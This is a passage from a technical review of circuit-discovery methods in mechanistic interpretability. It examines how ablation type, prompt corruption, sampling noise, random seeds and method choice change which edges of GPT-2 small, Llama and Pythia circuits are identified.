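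For ACDC, the mismatch in ablation fully explains the earlier failure. The evidence is less clear for the other two methods, because Miller and colleagues also changed them to score edges instead of nodes. X-Proportion has only four active parts, including the input and output, so it can have little of the redundancy found in trained models. Even with matching ablations, some methods would still disagree about an OR gate.

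The same reasoning applies to anything that stays constant across a task's prompts. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes the general case of a sub-circuit with a constant, nonzero output. A proposed circuit that omits this sub-circuit is likely to score very badly under zero ablation and very well under resampling.

In IOI, one such constant is the expectation that a name comes next. Zero ablation destroys it, so a faithful circuit has to include the mechanism that produces it. Mean ablation over IOI prompts preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. In a discussion of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a blog post about the paper, a reader pointed out that a mean over ordinary web text would not preserve it, and Miller and colleagues accepted the correction. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless the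 researcher specifies the prompts used to compute the mean.

### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

The way a researcher corrupts a prompt can also change which heads seem important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted the second "John" in IOI sentences in two ways. They either replaced it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or added random noise to its embedding. They then restored the clean output of one head at a time and flagged any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Comparing their lists gives these overlaps:

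| Metric | Heads flagged with a swapped name | Heads flagged with noise | In both | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 7 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0.44 |

Two random sets of seven heads would overlap by about 0.025, so the agreement is far above chance. The disagreement looks more serious when the metric is probability, where the lists differ by five heads, than when it is logit difference, where they differ by one.

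Heads that oppose the right answer are easy to miss when effects are measured by probability. With a swapped name, "Mary" has a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring such a head can lower it by at most 0.03. The cutoff for flagging a head was a drop of about 0.027, and head 11.10, one of two heads known to oppose the right answer, caused a smaller drop.

Noise causes a different problem, because it seems to disrupt the mechanism under study. Wang and colleagues found that head 0.10, which detects repeated words, helps with IOI, but under noise it appeared to harm performance. The name mover heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to "Mary", but with noise they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". Swapping the name instead preserved their usual pattern but reversed the roles of the two names. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative but recommend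 swapping words over adding noise wherever a suitable replacement exists.

On the year-comparison task, they describe the heads found by swapping as mostly different from those found by noise. When logit difference is the metric, the two lists share three of ten heads.

The results also depended on which word Zhang and Nanda corrupted. When they replaced "Mary" and the first "John" with unrelated names and left the second "John" alone, logit difference identified all three name movers and the two heads that oppose them, but none of the heads from earlier stages of the circuit. This list has an overlap of only 0.33 with the one from swapping the second "John". They suggest that changing the second "John" shows where the model tracks which name is the answer, while changing the earlier names shows where it handles the names themselves.

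### Missing information and misleading information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage an ablation can do. Deletion removes information the model needed, and only this kind of damage reflects how important the component was. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model treats the prompt as a different one or has to combine conflicting signals.

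For example, suppose a model adds two signals, a and b, and answers "yes" when the sum is above 0. Both signals are 1 on one prompt and −3 on another. If a researcher sets either signal to 0 on the first prompt, the sum is 1 and the answer is still "yes". If the researcher instead patches in that signal's value from the second prompt, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2 and the answer flips. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs similar cases, where patching any one component flips the decision but removing any one component from the weights does not. These models have no backup mechanism, though an analyst might infer one from this pattern.

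To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace each ablated signal with the constant a* that minimizes the average of

L(M(x, a), M(x))

over the task's prompts. Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with a in place of the signal, and L measures the difference between them. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are constants themselves, so they cannot beat the best constant. Resampling uses values drawn at random, and the average damage from random values cannot be lower than the damage from the best one.

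On IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component raised loss 33% as much as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. The optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing. By that reasoning, most of a typical component's apparent importance under those methods came from the replacement value.

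The type of ablation also affects how close a known circuit seems to be to the best for its size. The hand-built IOI circuit seems fairly close under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a 29% lower loss. It seems far from the best under the other kinds of ablation, where circuits with fewer edges had losses 84–85% lower.

Li and Janson conclude that optimal ablation is the better way to evaluate circuits. A lower loss alone cannot establish this, because the method's constants are chosen to lower the loss. The comparison with counterfactual ablation is more informative. Optimal ablation is not guaranteed a lower loss there, because a matched prompt can carry useful information about the original, but it still allowed a 32% lower loss with 1,000 edges. However, a trained constant can also supply anything the task's prompts share, such as the expectation of a name,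 and the circuit then does not have to explain it.

The name also refers to more than one procedure. Li and Janson train the constants together with the circuit, because the best constant for one component depends on which other components are switched off. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains a constant for each component separately and reuses those constants throughout the search.

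Other recent work suggests that these problems extend beyond GPT-2 small. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three other popular interventions push internal signals away from their natural distribution. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found docstring circuits with interchange ablation, then rescored them with mean ablation. Accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B kept 0.92. Circuits that stayed accurate under other ablations generally kept most of the graph, which suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges ablated. If so, the small circuits researchers usually want would be the most sensitive to the choice of ablation.

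### Whether the resulting circuits conflict

One reply is that circuits found with different ablations cannot contradict each other because they are answers to different questions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) accordingly evaluates each circuit together with a stated patching setting. On this view, "the edge is in the circuit under zero ablation" and "the edge is not in the circuit under resampling" are both true of X-Proportion.

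Researchers can test this reply by matching the ablations, which should remove the disagreement if the ablation is its only source. Matching them did remove it for ACDC on X-Proportion. The reply also applies to the heads that Zhang and Nanda found by corrupting different names, and to whether an IOI circuit should include the mechanism that predicts that a name comes next. In each case, we can state in advance the question each ablation answers and see why the answers differ.

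Some disagreements arise because an ablation measured something badly, not because it addressed a different question. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rose steadily as they used more prompts to calculate the mean. A mean over a handful of prompts is a noisy estimate of the mean over many, and a circuit's performance under that noise is of no interest. The apparent harm done by head 0.10 is also better explained by a broken mechanism than by a different question. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes a useful check, which is to compare an ablation with an arbitrary change of the same size in the same place.

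The reply also doesn't justify a general claim that holds under only one ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits seemed slightly specialized for the group of prompts that produced them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling, but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. They concluded that it came from the resampled signals and not from genuine specialization. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence for this in the larger models, because their accuracy collapsed almost completely, leaving little room for any advantage to appear.

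Some findings depend much less on the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit using zero, mean, resample and Gaussian replacements. It scored each ranking of heads by how reliably backup heads placed above other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement. A conditional ranking, designed to expose backups, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across all four replacements.

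Researchers can also disagree when they specify the same ablations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation to find circuits in models trained to have very few nonzero weights. A replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits, but a commenter reported generally finding the opposite. The replication used different tasks and models, so the two results may be compatible, but the difference in ablation cannot explain why they are opposite. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that ACDC's visiting order affects its circuit even when the ablation is fixed, with both interchange and zero ablation.

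Finally, people often want to know how a model works when nothing is ablated, and a circuit that depends on one replacement value is a poor guide to that. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard, which requires the circuit's output to stay within a set distance of the full model's output for every value that the excluded signals can take over a continuous range of inputs. They certified such circuits in small vision models with software that proves bounds on a network's output. In the same models, tiny changes to the replacement values could break circuits that had passed ordinary tests on sampled inputs. The standard does not settle every dispute about ablation, because it only covers values that real inputs in the chosen range can produce. In X-Proportion, all of those values carry the same positional information, so the disputed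 edge would still be left out.

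## How much one method disagrees with itself

An analyst needs to know how much each method's results vary between runs before attributing a disagreement to differences between the methods. If EAP-IG returns different edges on two samples of IOI sentences, its results would also differ somewhat from those of another equally good method.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as an estimation problem. The goal is to estimate the average effect of ablating each edge over all prompts that belong to the task. Researchers do this by averaging over a dataset, then apply a selection rule, such as keeping the top k edges, to turn the estimates into a circuit. The estimates vary slightly from one dataset to the next, and because the rule either keeps or drops each edge, a small change can swap one edge for another.

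Suppose a circuit has room for two edges, and the true average effects of three candidates are 0.50 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.20 for C. The right choice is A and B. Each edge's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of half its average. With 100 prompts, the typical error in an average is a tenth of that standard deviation, or about 0.01 for B and for C, which is as large as the gap between them. If the errors are independent, C scores higher than B in about one sample in four, and the method returns A and C. That circuit and the right one share one edge out of three, an overlap of 0.33.

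More data would fix this because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the error would be about 0.001, and C would almost never score higher than B. But if B and C were exactly tied at 0.20, each would score higher about half the time, however many prompts the researcher used.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues first measured exact effects by patching every edge of GPT-2 small on every prompt in an IOI dataset. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, as in the example. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equaled the mean in the example, C would win more than a third of the time.

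An edge can matter more in some prompts than in others and still have a precisely known average, so variation between prompts isn't necessarily an error. Measuring how much the final circuit changes when the dataset changes tests the method's consistency more directly. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts repeated and others dropped out. They also tried freshly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which is about ten times as large. The tasks were IOI, comparing years, and subject-verb agreement (SVA), which requires choosing between a singular and a plural verb.

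They report the average overlap between pairs of circuits. The paraphrasing test covered only five of the eight combinations of model and task in their tables, so the last two columns compare all three tests on those five. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Overlap, all results | Overlap, same five combinations | Circuit error, same five |
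|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Sampling noise alone doesn't explain the low bootstrap overlaps well. A bootstrap dataset is meant to imitate a fresh sample, so at equal size the two should produce similar overlaps. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse, disagreeing with the model on 66% of prompts for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh datasets. The two sets of runs probably differed in some other way, such as dataset size or content, and the overlap between circuits from fresh datasets may be the better guide to ordinary noise.

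Méloux and colleagues also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. On IOI, the bootstrap overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small, 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 in its instruction-tuned version. But when run once on each model with the same type of scoring, EAP-IG kept only 20 edges in GPT-2 small and seven in each Llama model. Two seven-edge circuits that share four edges have an overlap of only 0.40. The Llama circuits also disagreed with the model on about two thirds of the bootstrap prompts, so much of the instability was in circuits that explained little. On SVA, GPT-2 small's circuit had a single edge and an overlap of 1.00, so that task can't settle the matter, and the evidence for an effect of model size comes mostly from IOI.

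Overlap also counts every edge equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could have a stable core of important edges while its minor edges keep changing.

A method's overlap with itself gives a rough baseline for comparing it with other methods. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's overlap with itself was 0.67 under bootstrap and 0.88 on fresh datasets. Another method whose overlap with EAP-IG is 0.7 might differ from it little more than EAP-IG differs from itself, but resampling could not explain an overlap of 0.2. The baseline would have to be measured again for circuits of a different size.

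### New names and new sentence patterns

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a narrower test that changed only the names in the IOI prompts. EAP has no random step, so the same prompts always produce the same circuit. With new names, it selected different edges, and the overlap fell as the circuits grew, even though larger circuits overlap more by chance. The overlap probably fell because the few strongest edges score much higher than the rest, while scores further down the ranking are as close together as those of B and C.

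The paper presents this as evidence against a single, privileged IOI circuit. But ordinary sampling noise could produce the same pattern, because samples of prompts differ partly in which names they contain. Rerunning circuit discovery with many more names in each dataset would help distinguish the two explanations.

Changing the sentence template seems to have a different kind of effect. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, which followed templates such as "The [noun] that the [noun]" and "The [noun] said the [noun]". The circuits formed two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Adding more prompts would make the average more precise, but the groups would stay separate and the average would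 still depend on the mix of templates.

In one case, the circuits for two prompts with different templates had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular ones. When Wu and colleagues kept only the first prompt's circuit intact, the model instead gave singular verbs 0.22 more probability than plural ones.

The abstract ICML published for *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task is impossible. The full paper says that this may be unattainable, which fits the evidence better because tests on a limited set of templates cannot rule out a circuit that covers them all.

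Differences in method may explain why these results appear to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the SVA prompts, and they averaged scores over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Wu and colleagues cite the 2025 version of the Méloux paper as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, and *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites it to similar effect. In the 2026 revision, however, paraphrasing changed the circuits least of the three tests.

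### Different circuits from the same prompts

Some reruns differ even though the model, the prompts and the ablation stay the same. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports runs of ACDC on IOI that changed only the order of the heads within each layer, and runs of two mask-based methods, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, with different random seeds. A seed sets the starting values of the switches and the noise that training adds to them. All the runs in this table used GPT-2 small.

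| Method | What changed | Average edges per run | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, interchange ablation | Order of heads | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, zero ablation | Order of heads | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | Seed | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning, task-specific loss | Seed | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| DiscoGP, 20 runs | Seed | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |

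With interchange ablation, about half the edges in a typical ACDC circuit appeared in every run. With zero ablation, only about a seventh did. The circuits were still fairly accurate when the heads were reordered, averaging 91% with interchange ablation and 88% with zero ablation. The mask-based circuits were more accurate, at 97% or above.

The last two columns depend on the number of runs. Each extra run can only shrink the set of edges found every time and enlarge the set found at least once, so these counts are not comparable with an average overlap between pairs of runs. The overlap between a pair of DiscoGP runs on IOI was 0.185. That is far above chance, but still low enough that a different method with an overlap of only 0.2 with DiscoGP would match it about as well as another DiscoGP run does.

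Edge Pruning was more consistent across runs with KL divergence than with the task-specific loss. The lowest overlap between any two runs was 0.34 with KL divergence and 0.06 with the task-specific loss. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggests that KL divergence forces the method to keep edges that support the model's output in general. If so, some of the extra consistency comes from edges that have little to do with choosing between the names.

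Redundant edges would produce this sort of instability, because the order or the starting values determine which of two interchangeable edges is kept. ACDC's threshold may also contribute, since the effect of removing an edge can fall just below it in one order and just above it in another. Either way, a researcher could not learn which order or seed to use by adding more prompts. Fixing the order makes ACDC repeatable, but the choice of order is still arbitrary because the numbering of heads within a layer has no meaning.

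### CEAP: a better score for each edge

Wu and colleagues try to reduce resampling noise with a new method called CEAP, or conductance-based edge attribution patching. Like EAP-IG, it follows the model along a path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Let a_k be the signal on an edge at step k of K, and g_k the gradient of the performance measure at that step. The two scores are

EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ g_k

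CEAP: Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

with both sums running from k = 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG treats the signal as if it moved at a steady rate, while CEAP multiplies each gradient by the movement that took place at that step.

The difference can reverse the ranking of two edges. In an example from the paper, a signal rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3 over three equal stretches of the path. The output rises one for one with the signal in the first and last stretches but is flat in the middle, so the edge's true effect is 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11, which puts this edge above another whose true effect is 1. CEAP gets 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. CEAP would also correct the problem with min(1, a + b) when both signals rise early in the path. It gives each edge 0.5 as long as the signals rise together, however fast they rise.

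Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each edge, CEAP ranks the edges in the same order as patching them one at a time. EAP-IG sometimes ranks them differently. The theorem does not cover redundant edges, such as the two inputs to min(1, a + b), because their effects are not separate. It does not cover sampling either, so the claim that CEAP is more stable depends on experiments.

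For each template, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They tested three tasks and four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, but they were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods score edges while the whole model is running, and that ablating the excluded edges changes the signals those scores depend on.

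### Certified Circuits: a vote over many subsamples

Anani and colleagues keep the existing discovery algorithm and run it on many reduced versions of the dataset:

1. Delete each prompt with a fixed probability p, and run the algorithm on the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge is selected.
3. Keep an edge if a statistical test shows that its selection rate is above a threshold t, such as 90%. Rule it out if the test shows that its rate of exclusion is above t. Abstain on all other edges, which also stay out of the circuit.

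The resulting certificate covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where r is log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts, p = 0.95 and t = 0.90, which gives r = 9.

For example, with nine substituted prompts, the deletion step removes all nine with probability 0.95⁹, or 0.63, and the algorithm then receives the same data as before. The substitutions can affect only the other 37% of runs, so a selection rate above 90% cannot fall below 53%.

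The edge is therefore certain to keep a majority, apart from the 0.1% chance of error that Anani and colleagues allow in estimating the rates. They prove only this, although their theorem is stated more strongly, as a guarantee that the decision to keep the edge stays the same. An edge selected in 53% of runs would miss the 90% threshold, so repeating the whole procedure on the edited prompts could leave it out.

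Nine edits is also a small change. A bootstrap sample of 100 prompts typically omits about 37 of them, which is far outside the certified range. Higher deletion rates extend the range but leave the algorithm with very little data. With 100 prompts, the average run has only five at p = 0.95. On the year-comparison task, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.99 and certified 50 edits. With 100 prompts, that rate leaves one prompt per run on average, and more than a third of runs have none.

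On IOI, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the model's edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. In an image classifier whose components were neurons, circuits from 40 repetitions with different random deletions overlapped by 0.97 on average. For that classifier, the 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one run, because the researchers could store the scores for each image and reuse them. ACDC has no such scores, so certifying its circuits would take far more computation.

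The certificate holds only for one fixed algorithm, including its ablation, performance measure and search order. If ACDC always visits *a* before *b* in an OR gate, it will keep *b* in every subsample, and *b* will be certified. If the order were reversed, *a* would be certified instead. With a mask-based method that uses a new seed for each run, *a* and *b* might each be selected about half the time. The procedure would then abstain on both, and the resulting circuit would include neither, even though the model needs at least one of them.

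## How far different methods diverge on the same task

Researchers usually compare circuit discovery methods by how faithful their circuits are, or by how closely they match a circuit found by hand. Few have counted the edges that two methods' circuits share, and the reported overlaps vary widely. On one copying task, circuits from ACDC and attribution patching overlapped by 0.25 to 0.60. In the largest study, which varied many other settings along with the scoring rule, the median overlap between two circuits was 0.04, though differences in circuit size account for much of that low figure.

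### Comparisons with circuits found by hand

The early studies treated a hand-built circuit as the right answer. By that standard, Syed and colleagues found EAP better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues tested how reliably Edge Pruning and ACDC ranked hand-identified components above others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Edge Pruning scored 0.83 on IOI and ACDC scored 0.81. On the year-comparison task, Edge Pruning scored 0.92 and ACDC scored 0.96.

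Two methods can score similarly but find different circuits. If each recovers half of a 20-head reference circuit, they might recover the same ten heads or have no recovered heads in common.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software toolkit for circuit discovery, ran six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared the top 15 components from each with 15 heads from the hand-built circuit. Three were EAP, EAP-IG and the related EAP-GP. The others were ACDC, IBCircuit (a trained method, like the learned masks) and CD-T, which splits each signal into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the model.

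| Algorithm | Reference heads found, out of 15 | Jaccard overlap with reference | Recovery under patching | Faithfulness under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

CD-T's top 15 components were all 12 MLPs and three heads outside the reference circuit. EAP's top 15 included only one MLP. The two lists therefore share between one and four components, a Jaccard overlap of 0.03 to 0.15.

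Part of this contrast comes from the reference circuit, which leaves out MLPs, so a method that favors them will score badly. The faithfulness scores are also for larger selections than the 15 components in the comparison. ACDC's poor results are weak evidence about its search, because *CircuitKIT* had to convert ACDC's set of edges into a fixed number of components.

### Estimated effects and measured effects

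Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with direct activation patching, which measures the effects that EAP and EAP-IG estimate. They scored every edge of GPT-2 small with all three methods on six tasks, then used the same greedy search to build circuits from each set of scores.

EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the patching scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. Even so, the resulting circuits could perform quite differently. On IOI, the patching circuit quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8 as edges were added, while the EAP and EAP-IG circuits leveled off near 0.6. This gap appeared with logit difference as the measure, but not with KL divergence.

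A few edges with very large effects can produce a high correlation across all 32,491 edges. But a circuit of several hundred edges also depends on the order of many edges with moderate effects, where the estimates may be much less accurate. The rankings fit this explanation, since EAP-IG agreed with patching better than EAP did only among about the top 50 edges. Over the full list, EAP's ranking was closer to patching's.

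A circuit can also resemble the patching circuit and still be unfaithful. On subject-verb agreement, at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but its faithfulness was poor. Hanna and colleagues think this is probably because it lacked a single edge, from the input to the first MLP. On IOI, the smallest EAP circuit to include 90% of the hand-identified components had a faithfulness of 0, while the equivalent circuit for comparing years had a faithfulness of 0.51.

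Direct patching is also an imperfect standard, because it scores each edge separately and can miss redundancy. On a task about naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, but neither patching circuit did. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuit may have done so by leaving out heads that push the model away from the right answer.

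### Overlap between families

Bayat Makou and colleagues made the most direct comparison between method families. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, in which the model should continue a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". ACDC's circuits had overlaps of 0.25 to 0.60 with EAP and EAP-IG circuits of the same size, where overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. This means that 40% to 75% of each circuit's edges were also in the other.

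However, many of these circuits did not work. In the larger models, EAP-IG's circuits of this size lost nearly all of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept most of it. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much two good circuits from different families of methods would differ.

Few direct figures exist for the overlap between circuits found by learned masks and those found by attribution. Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP by faithfulness, task performance and resemblance to hand-built circuits, but they did not count how many edges the methods had in common. Such a count would be hard to interpret because the circuits differed so much in faithfulness. When each method kept 3.4% of the edges, using 200 IOI examples, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Only Edge Pruning did better than guessing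 between the two names, which gives 0.69.

Comparing circuits of equal faithfulness creates a different problem, because their sizes differ and this limits how much they can overlap. On IOI, Edge Pruning's circuit with 1.2% of the edges was as faithful as ACDC's with 3.2%. Even if the smaller circuit lay inside the larger one, their overlap would be only about 0.38.

*APP* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared path patching, which tests routes between components one by one, with pruning, which removes parts the model doesn't need. The pruning circuits were much larger, but they included most of the heads that path patching had identified. Jaccard overlap would be low because the circuits differ so much in size, which would make the results look more contradictory than they are.

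A comparison involving learned masks would also need to account for how much the same method's circuits vary between runs. Across 12 random seeds, Edge Pruning's IOI circuits overlapped by 0.52 to 0.64.

The *MIB* benchmark ranks methods by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that EAP-IG had the best average performance on the benchmark. The area is a reasonable measure for comparing performance, but two methods could get the same score by selecting entirely different edges.

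Results from a competition based on the benchmark suggest that some of the disagreement comes from error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several sets of results worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. Syed and colleagues had earlier improved their recovery of the docstring circuit by running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept. Combining methods should help if their errors partly cancel out, but it could also help if each method had found a different member of a redundant pair, in which case neither had made an error.

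It should be practical to measure the missing overlaps, since *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* ran ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. However, the available Edge Pruning code did not support the attention-only model used for the docstring task.

### Variants of attribution patching

Methods within one family can also return very different circuits. Méloux and colleagues varied how they calculated gradients, combined scores across prompts and performed ablations. They then compared each circuit with the median circuit for the same model and task.

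The table shows four variants on IOI that differ only in where they take the gradients: at the clean prompt (EAP), along a blend of the two prompts' inputs, along a blend of their internal activations, or just at the two endpoints. The number of shared edges follows from the reported sizes and overlaps.

| Gradient calculation | GPT-2 small: edges | Shared with 20-edge median | Overlap | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: edges | Shared with 6-edge median | Overlap |
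|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 0.39 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 5 | 1 | 0.04 | 12 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Two endpoints | 19 | 16 | 0.70 | 9 | 1 | 0.07 |

The low overlaps between the Llama circuits are weak evidence of competing explanations, because none of the circuits explains much of the model's behavior. The circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and all four gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts.

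The GPT-2 results are stronger evidence that the methods diverge. All four circuits gave a different answer from the model on only 10–11% of prompts, yet the activation-based circuit shared only one edge with the median circuit. Its small size limited the overlap to 0.25 at most, but it also missed most of the edges it could have shared. However, the error measure is fairly lenient because it counts only whether the circuit and the model give the same answer. A circuit can therefore match the model while favoring the right name by a much smaller margin.

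Other settings also affected which edges were selected. On the year-comparison task in the same Llama model, the median circuit had 28 edges. EAP-IG's usual settings produced a circuit with 16 edges, all of them in the median circuit, for an overlap of 0.57. When Méloux and colleagues took the median score across prompts instead of the sum, the circuit had 10 edges and shared three with the median circuit, for an overlap of 0.09. The 16-edge and 10-edge circuits each disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts.

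The lowest overlap on IOI in these tests was 0.016, in the standard version of Llama-3.2-1B, where a 448-edge circuit was compared with the median circuit and contained all seven of its edges. A score close to zero can therefore mean that one circuit contains all of another's edges plus hundreds more.

### Varying every setting at once

Mahale ran the largest comparison, on IOI in GPT-2 small. Each specification fixed seven settings: the discovery objective (the rule for scoring edges), the ablation, the prompt corruption method, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale committed to an analysis plan before the main experiment.

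One of the seven objectives crashed every time, leaving six objectives and 15,840 specifications. Of these specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not. All six objectives belong to the attribution family, so the results do not show how far attribution differs from ACDC or learned masks.

The mean overlap between two circuits was 0.14 and the median was 0.04. Only 1% of pairs overlapped by more than 0.8, and a quarter overlapped by 0.002 or less.

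Mahale also used fixed code to turn each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement gave the circuit's main layers (early, middle or late) and its size class. Two specifications produced different statements 73% of the time. With nine statements in use, the highest possible rate was 89%. The most common statement (41%) described a "distributed" circuit mainly in early layers, and the next (28%) described a "sparse" circuit mainly in late layers.

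Holding the metric constant reduced the rate of disagreement from 73% to 59%, more than fixing any other setting. Fixing the ablation or the discovery objective reduced it to 70%, and fixing the seed, which here controlled the sample of prompts, made almost no difference. Two analysts who agree on how to score edges but make all their other choices independently could therefore still reach different conclusions about as often as before.

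### Size, accuracy and discarded specifications

Differences in circuit size explain much of the low overlap in Mahale's study. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can overlap by at most 0.001. Based on the number of circuits of each size, about 47% of all pairs could overlap by at most 0.04, even if the larger circuit always contained the smaller one.

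Mahale doesn't report the average overlap between circuits of equal size, but the published figures, including an overall mean of 0.14, put it between 0.25 and 0.68. The lower limit assumes that circuits of different sizes overlap as much as possible, and the upper limit assumes that they share nothing. Identical circuits raise the equal-size average, since the 7,561 specifications produced only 3,218 distinct circuits.

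Size also affected the statements. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the rate of disagreement fell from 73% to 27%, against 42% for random circuits. The breakdown shows how much these averages hide:

| Edges | Specifications | Different statements, discovered circuits | Different statements, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
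| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Overall, 27% of the equal-size pairs led to different statements. That figure understates the disagreement at the sizes that matter most in practice, because about 40% of the pairs had 5,000 or more edges, where every circuit led to the same statement. Between 20 and 2,000 edges, a range that includes the few hundred edges researchers often aim for in GPT-2 small, the disagreement rate averaged 46%.

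Discovered circuits with up to 200 edges agreed with one another more often than random circuits did. From 500 to 2,000 edges, they agreed less often than random circuits, but only because a large random circuit touches nearly every component and so almost always leads to the same statement, regardless of how the model works.

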